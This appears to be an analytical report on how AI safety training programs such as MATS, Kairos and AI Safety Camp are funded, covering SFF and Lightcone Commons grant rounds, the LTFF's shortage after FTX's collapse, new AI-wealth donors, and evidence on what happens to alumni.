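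A track's Recommenders may have given a program nothing because they liked other options more or saw that someone else was already funding it, so a zero in the table doesn't prove that they disliked it. If the Freedom Track hadn't funded AI Safety Camp, the Main Track might have. Still, PIBBSS is very unlikely to have been offered close to $1 million without at least one strong supporter on the Freedom Track.

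Those three Recommenders had a great deal of influence over the round. SFF expected the Freedom Track to direct $2–4 million, and it directed $13.99 million, or 41% of the total. That is about $4.7 million per person, compared with $2.5 million on the Main Track and $0.6 million on the Fairness Track. Two of the three, Nell Watson and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, agreed to be named, and both had served on the Freedom Track the year before, according to SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). SFF publishes totals only by track, so an outsider can't tell which of the three supported PIBBSS.

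Tallinn chose to give the Recommenders this influence. As the Funder, he sets the weights and approves the final amounts, so the Freedom Track's large share reflects his trust in its Recommenders as well as their enthusiasm. A program that wants SFF money therefore has to impress at least one Recommender he trusts. Because Recommenders often change between rounds, a program funded one year can't count on being funded the next.

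PIBBSS's roughly $1 million was also mostly conditional. Only $20,000 was unconditional, and PIBBSS had already received that as a Speculation Grant. The rest was a pledge from Tallinn to match, dollar for dollar, up to $994,000 that PIBBSS raised from other donors by June 30, 2026.

Applicants choose their own matching rate, from $0.25 to $4 of SFF money for each outside dollar. The algorithm favors those who accept a matching pledge because it counts the good that the outside money would do. SFF hopes that matching will make organizations less dependent on one donor. It may, but a program with no fundraising staff could find it hard to raise the outside money, and some matching donors might have given anyway.

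MATS's $289,000 had no matching condition, but it was only about 1% of the $23.6 million MATS got from Open Philanthropy that year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) also estimates that MATS would have received just $220,000 more if the fund had had another $15 million to distribute. The Recommenders probably thought more money would do more good elsewhere because MATS was already well funded.

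### The 2026 round

SFF's main 2026 round used the same three-track design. Tallinn gave about $35 million of the $64 million total, roughly what he gave in 2025. Almost all of the growth therefore came from Moskovitz, who already funds most of Coefficient Giving's grants. SFF's Recommenders still evaluated the applications, so a program could get Moskovitz's money through SFF without convincing Coefficient Giving's staff.

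The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) advance estimates of a round's size are only a rough guide for applicants. The totals in *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* exceeded the estimate in every round from the second half of 2022 through 2025.

SFF's three smaller rounds of 2026 are on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with $2–4 million each. They offer little to an ordinary AI safety course or fellowship. SFF expected to announce the results by the end of November.

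### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons offers the S-process to any number of donors. Habryka's organization, Lightcone Infrastructure, runs Lightcone Commons and plans to hold a round every three months. Evaluators rank projects, and donors either choose projects themselves or decide which evaluators to follow. Donors can see most of the evaluations before they commit money.

When several donors want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in the round. For example, if Tallinn gives $10 million, the LTFF gives $2 million, and both want to fund a $60,000 bootcamp, Tallinn would pay $50,000 and the LTFF $10,000. If only one of them wanted the bootcamp to have more than $60,000, that donor would pay all of the extra.

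Trainees may find Lightcone Commons easier to use than SFF. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, charities, companies and individuals can all apply, and Lightcone will act as fiscal sponsor for individuals whose work counts as charitable. Applicants don't need a Speculation Grant first. Evaluators can also recommend people who never applied.

The first round was expected to distribute $15–25 million, with Tallinn, Moskovitz, the LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund among the donors. Lightcone imported almost all the LTFF applications that applicants had agreed to share, so trainees who had applied to the LTFF were considered without reapplying. By mid-November, Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* had announced that the round's grants had been decided.

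Donors pay a 5% fee on top of their grants, of which 3% goes to the platform and 2% to the evaluators whose advice they follow. An evaluator who directs $1 million would earn $20,000. This income lets evaluators spend serious time on the work, but it also gives them a reason to seek the trust of the largest donors.

The fee created a conflict of interest when the LTFF joined, because Habryka was an LTFF manager and also ran the platform that would receive about $2 million of the LTFF's money. Lightcone agreed to waive both parts of the fee, about $100,000 in total, on that contribution.

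A reader who replied to Parikh's announcement welcomed the waiver but thought it didn't address the more important problem, bias in who gets the grants. Because AI safety is a small field, some of the money will probably go to friends and former colleagues of the grantmakers. The reader considered this unavoidable and acceptable, as long as everyone recognizes it.

SFF's 2025 round shows how hard it is to avoid such connections. Two of its Main Track Recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was recommended for $1,607,000. All but $46,000 of that came from the Freedom Track. In earlier SFF rounds, Recommenders had to declare their conflicts and could not fund the organizations concerned, but other Recommenders could. Under a rule like that, evaluators may still favor organizations run by colleagues they know.

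## Funding gaps after 2022 and the dispute over training more people

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange once worth $32 billion, went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organizations, according to *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* (2022), which cites The New York Times. About $500 million of that was an investment in the AI company Anthropic, leaving perhaps $30 million for the other organizations. The LTFF would still have needed more than three years to give away $30 million at its 2022 pace.

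Organizations that had received money from FTX risked having to return it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, set its grant aside and had returned it to the bankruptcy estate by 2024, minus legal and administrative costs. ARC explained in *Funding from FTX* that the decision was easy because it had spent little of the money and had other supporters. It thought the question was harder for groups that had spent their grants and might struggle to raise more.

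Open Philanthropy invited emergency applications from groups that had lost FTX grants. It warned them that its funding bar was now higher and looked for other large donors to help, according to Longterm Wiki.

After FTX collapsed, training programs' fortunes depended a great deal on who else supported them. Open Philanthropy recommended $3.6 million for the third MATS cohort in the same month FTX failed. AI Safety Camp had no such backer. In June 2023 it froze a year's worth of salary for three staff, and its operations coordinator had to leave. That December, the camp's *Funding case* told donors that they would decide whether the tenth camp took place. It is unclear how much of the camp's trouble was due to FTX, since Open Philanthropy had also evaluated the camp and turned it down.

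The camp survived on a small budget. A year later, in *Funding Case*, Remmelt, Linsefors and Kralisch (2024) asked for $40,000 to run 25 projects, or $300,000 to pay stipends for 40. The smaller sum is less than the combined stipend and maximum computing allowance of one technical fellow at MATS today.

### The LTFF runs short

Two LTFF reports allow a rough comparison of the fund's grantmaking before and during the shortage. Bergal and colleagues covered January 2022 to April 2023, and Zhang, Parikh and colleagues covered the next 11 months. The acceptance rates below exclude desk rejections, which are applications the fund turned down without a full evaluation.

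| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | $13.0M | $6.29M |
| Recommended per month | $0.81M | $0.57M |
| Acceptance rate | 50.0% | 23.7% |
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Average grant paid | $37,000 | $38,000 |

Monthly funding fell by 30%, while the acceptance rate fell by more than half, so lack of money can't explain the whole drop in acceptance. Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) also rose, from about 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. The average grant barely changed, so the LTFF responded by making fewer grants rather than smaller ones.

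The monthly rates are a poor guide to when the shortage began. The first period combines the ten months before FTX's collapse with the six months starting with the month of the collapse, and the fund was still spending about $1 million a month in the spring of 2023. The rates also cover all the LTFF's work, not just grants to trainees, and they don't measure how many rejected applicants found money elsewhere.

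On July 3, 2023, the LTFF had $992,870 in reserve, about one month's spending. It had already raised its standards at the end of 2022, to a level that would have excluded 28% of its earlier grants that year. It now put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that met the higher standard. Some of those applicants would have received money a year earlier, and they didn't necessarily know the status of their applications. One person who had applied in late April sent two emails over four months before getting an answer.

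The LTFF was also trying to become more independent of Open Philanthropy, which had supplied about 45% of its money in 2022. Bergal, who worked for both, agreed to step down as the fund's chair by the end of October 2023. Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grant with an offer to match small donors two to one for six months, up to $3.5 million. The idea was that the fund would have to convince other people of its value, and applicants who disagreed with Open Philanthropy would have another funder to apply to.

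The LTFF was short of money while it was becoming more independent of Open Philanthropy. EA Funds expected donors to give the LTFF about $120,000 a month, which Open Philanthropy's match would raise to $360,000, but the fund thought it could spend $1 million a month well. Donors gave more than expected and used up the whole match by late December. Zhang and colleagues put the worst of the shortage around September 2023, and by their next report the fund had relaxed its standards to roughly the early 2023 level. But two-thirds of the matched money came from Open Philanthropy, so the LTFF's finances became independent more slowly than its leadership did.

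### New money from AI companies

By 2026 the funders' problem had become spending money quickly enough. Coefficient Giving expected to direct about $1 billion to AI that year, and Kairos cited easier funding as one reason for its rapid expansion. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years. Some of that money would come from AI company employees who had become rich from their shares.

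When EA Funds announced the Transformative AI Fund, it cited Nan Ransohoff's estimate that AI wealth could add $37–100 billion a year to the amount people intend to give away. People may give less than they intend, and most of the money could go to other causes. But if AI safety got a tenth of the lower figure, it would receive $3.7 billion a year, about twice what the main funders expect to give in 2026.

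In global health, Coefficient Giving has already increased its 2026 support for charities recommended by GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion, partly because it similarly expects more giving in the future.

Much of the new money depends on the price of AI companies' shares, so a crash could shrink AI safety budgets as suddenly as FTX's failure did. Donations to the LTFF fell in 2023 after a bad year for cryptocurrency and technology shares, though that drop was milder. A program with two years of general support could probably survive a short slump that might close one that raises money for each cohort.

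Donors who own AI shares also have a conflict of interest, because they may dislike work that would make those shares less valuable. An advantage of the arrangement is that it would tend to provide the most money when AI companies are growing fastest, which is probably when the field needs it most.

### What the field lacks

If money is no longer the main constraint, the case for training depends on whether the field is short of the people these programs produce. The best evidence comes from MATS Research, which interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. They described plenty of talented junior researchers but too few senior ones to supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only so many people well, so an organization with enough money may still be unable to hire. Employers therefore choose candidates who need very little supervision, and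 they give the most weight to the opinion of someone they trust who has worked with the candidate.

This is a good argument for using fellowships to choose people, because a mentor gets to watch a fellow work for three months, but it is a weaker argument for producing more fellows. Saying that AI safety "lacks people" can mean that it lacks experienced people who can lead a team, and a 12-week program can't produce those directly. MATS hopes that its fellows will eventually become mentors, which is plausible but takes years.

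AI may make the problem worse. The organizations interviewed expect to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, as AI systems take over more of the coding. They expect to value people who can choose good research questions and spot bad AI-generated work. These findings are impressions from interviews rather than survey results. MATS has an interest in the subject, but as a training program it has little reason to exaggerate how hard it is for junior researchers to get hired.

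Kairos thinks the largest shortage is now of generalists, the people who start projects and run organizations, rather than researchers. It has launched a residency for them, and MATS has added a track for founders and field-builders. If Kairos is right, funders should shift training toward generalists before they increase the total number of trainees.

Muehlhauser thinks the worst shortage is of grantmakers. A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and Muehlhauser argues that without that hire the money would usually go unspent for another year.

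A commenter who has evaluated grants for SFF found this hard to believe and named five organizations, including MATS, that could each use another $10 million well. SFF's temporary evaluators spend a month or two investigating and then direct millions of dollars to groups like these. The commenter argued that if this process works, Coefficient Giving could do the same, and if it doesn't, SFF is doing harm.

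Muehlhauser replied that an organization can have room for more money without being the best use of it. In other cases, Coefficient Giving had recently funded the organization or hadn't yet found time to reassess it. Muehlhauser also expected new staff to spend much of their time finding gaps and recruiting founders to fill them, which takes far longer than answering applications.

The reply explains why Coefficient Giving's preferred kind of grantmaking needs more staff, but it explains less well why strong, familiar organizations should wait in a queue. Coefficient Giving has since shortened its investigations, so it seems to have been able to adopt some of the commenter's approach.

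Another critic estimated that the field had about 1,400 people working on AI safety and 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker. Since many of those workers are at companies or in government and don't need grants, the critic thought the field might already have enough grantmakers. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was too low and that the ratio should instead count everyone who could work in the field if funded, because finding those people is much of the job. The critic answered that nearly anyone might belong to that group, and that if there is plenty of money but not enough to spend it on, perhaps some grantmakers should start something themselves.

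EA Funds takes a similar view, arguing that AI safety is short of organizations. It says the field has many courses and fellowships to train people but much less help for anyone who wants to start an organization. Founding one can mean giving up a secure job for months of uncertain fundraising, so a quick first grant of $25,000 may determine whether someone tries.

Peter Favaloro's experience at Open Philanthropy supports both this view and Muehlhauser's. He said that a lack of grantmakers had held back its technical safety grants, but that when the team looked for what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund.

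Training programs also produce founders, though. MATS reports that its alumni have founded more than 30 initiatives and that 10% of alumni have co-founded an active AI safety startup. One alumnus wrote that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. Founders also need people to hire, so a shortage of organizations isn't by itself a reason to cut training.

Parikh thinks the main shortage is of people who notice neglected ideas. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh adds that full-time grantmakers find it hard to change course, partly because of commitments they have already made, and hard to develop conviction about low-status ideas. Parikh's view is hard to test because the good ideas that funders overlooked are hard to count. If Parikh is right, expanding the current pipeline could just produce more people who overlook the same ideas.

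### Applicants, places and mentors

The programs have no trouble attracting applicants. MATS received 878 completed applications for its seventh cohort, in winter 2024–25, and 2,210 for its tenth, in summer 2026, according to its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. It made about 120 offers for the tenth cohort, or one for every 18 applicants. SPAR expected to accept well over 500 of its 6,000 applicants, or more than one in 12. Kairos says that many of SPAR's additional applications are weaker, but the number of strong ones has also grown.

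Mentors seem less scarce at MATS than the interviews would suggest, and jobs are probably the tighter limit. MATS's *Summer 2025* records 115 mentor applicants and 57 mentors for 98 fellows. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 100 mentors for 120 fellows, so the number of mentors grew faster than the number of fellows. MATS can offer researchers a chance to try out possible employees, and a researcher who would mentor a fellow for one summer may not have time to manage a permanent employee.

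AI Safety Camp claims to avoid the mentor problem by looking for promising project leaders who are not yet well known. In the discussion under *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, a critic saw a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason for rejecting the camp. The critic argued that MATS had become more prestigious and that the best candidates would go there. The critic had heard from colleagues that the camp used to be good but saw no particular reason to believe it still was. Prestige is weak evidence of how much participants learn, but a program's low cost is an advantage only if its participants go on to do useful work.

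### What happens to alumni

Most alumni whose careers have been traced seem to stay in the field. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those, 78% were working on alignment, including 29% who were doing so independently. The true figure for all alumni could be anywhere from about 36%, if everyone who didn't reply had left the field, to about 90%, if they had all stayed. Independent research often depends on grants, so it doesn't show that an employer wanted to hire the person.

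MATS now says 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security, but gives no sample size or response rate. A separate MATS survey in 2025 got 123 replies. MATS treats the results as an upper limit on the program's impact because successful alumni were more likely to answer.

*Where do AI safety fellows go?* goes beyond MATS and covers 647 people from nine fellowships. About 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety, although the author estimated this quickly using AI tools and personal judgment. The data cover only people who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn, probably a third to a half of all alumni. People who have left the field have less reason to mention it, so the true share still working in AI safety is probably lower. In the same data, 11% of fellows went on to another fellowship, which may be useful training but may also mean that they couldn't find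 a job.

The smaller programs report totals rather than rates. Kairos identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after its programs, using automated searches that its staff then checked by hand. AI Safety Camp's *Funding Case* reports 43 jobs and 10 new organizations among its alumni. In an earlier appeal, the camp estimated that it produced one new researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 spent, which would be very cheap if the camp were responsible for all of them.

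None of these figures shows that a program caused its alumni to enter the field. A program that accepts one applicant in 18 chooses people who would probably have done well anyway, and many of them had already decided to work on AI safety when they applied.

Some of the evidence does bear on whether the programs made a difference. In the 2024 MATS survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. "Possibly" is a weak claim, and only 10% said that MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months. Kairos notes that many of its 80 people had taken part in no other AI safety program and that it surveys participants before and after. This makes it less likely that another program was responsible, but those people might still have entered the field without any program.

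Ryan Kidd, who helps lead MATS, argues that the alternative to training programs is worse than critics assume. Kidd expects that without them, junior researchers would seek individual grants, move to a city with many AI safety researchers and hope that a mentor answers their emails.

In 2023, the LTFF gave Gabriel Mukobi $40,680 to finish a master's degree at Stanford, after comparing Mukobi with the MATS graduates it was just barely willing to fund. The fund's managers expected Mukobi to get less alignment mentorship but more social support than an independent researcher would. Mukobi published several papers and got into four of six doctoral programs. One strong candidate is weak evidence, but good people do have other routes into the field.

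MATS could run a much better test by comparing the last applicants it admitted with those who just missed a place, and checking where both groups are two years later. It already ranks applicants and keeps a waiting list, which makes this comparison possible. Some of those who missed a place would join other fellowships, so the test would measure what MATS adds beyond their next-best option, which is what a funder needs to know when deciding whether to expand MATS.

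### Alumni who join AI companies

Another objection is that safety training may help AI companies build more powerful systems. In the 2024 survey, one respondent (1.4%) worked on AI capabilities. MATS later identified three alumni from the period who worked on capabilities. Two were on the Anthropic team that does the main training of its models, and one of them described the job as both alignment and pretraining. The third was working on startups intended to improve AI safety.

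Three out of roughly 157 alumni is a small number, although alumni who moved to capabilities work might be less likely to answer a safety program's survey. MATS's interviews also suggest that having some alumni inside the companies is useful, because a safety measure has to work in a real product without making it worse at other tasks, and outsiders can't study that properly. But the companies mostly fill the jobs that involve this work with engineers they already employ, so a fellowship is an unreliable way to get such a job.
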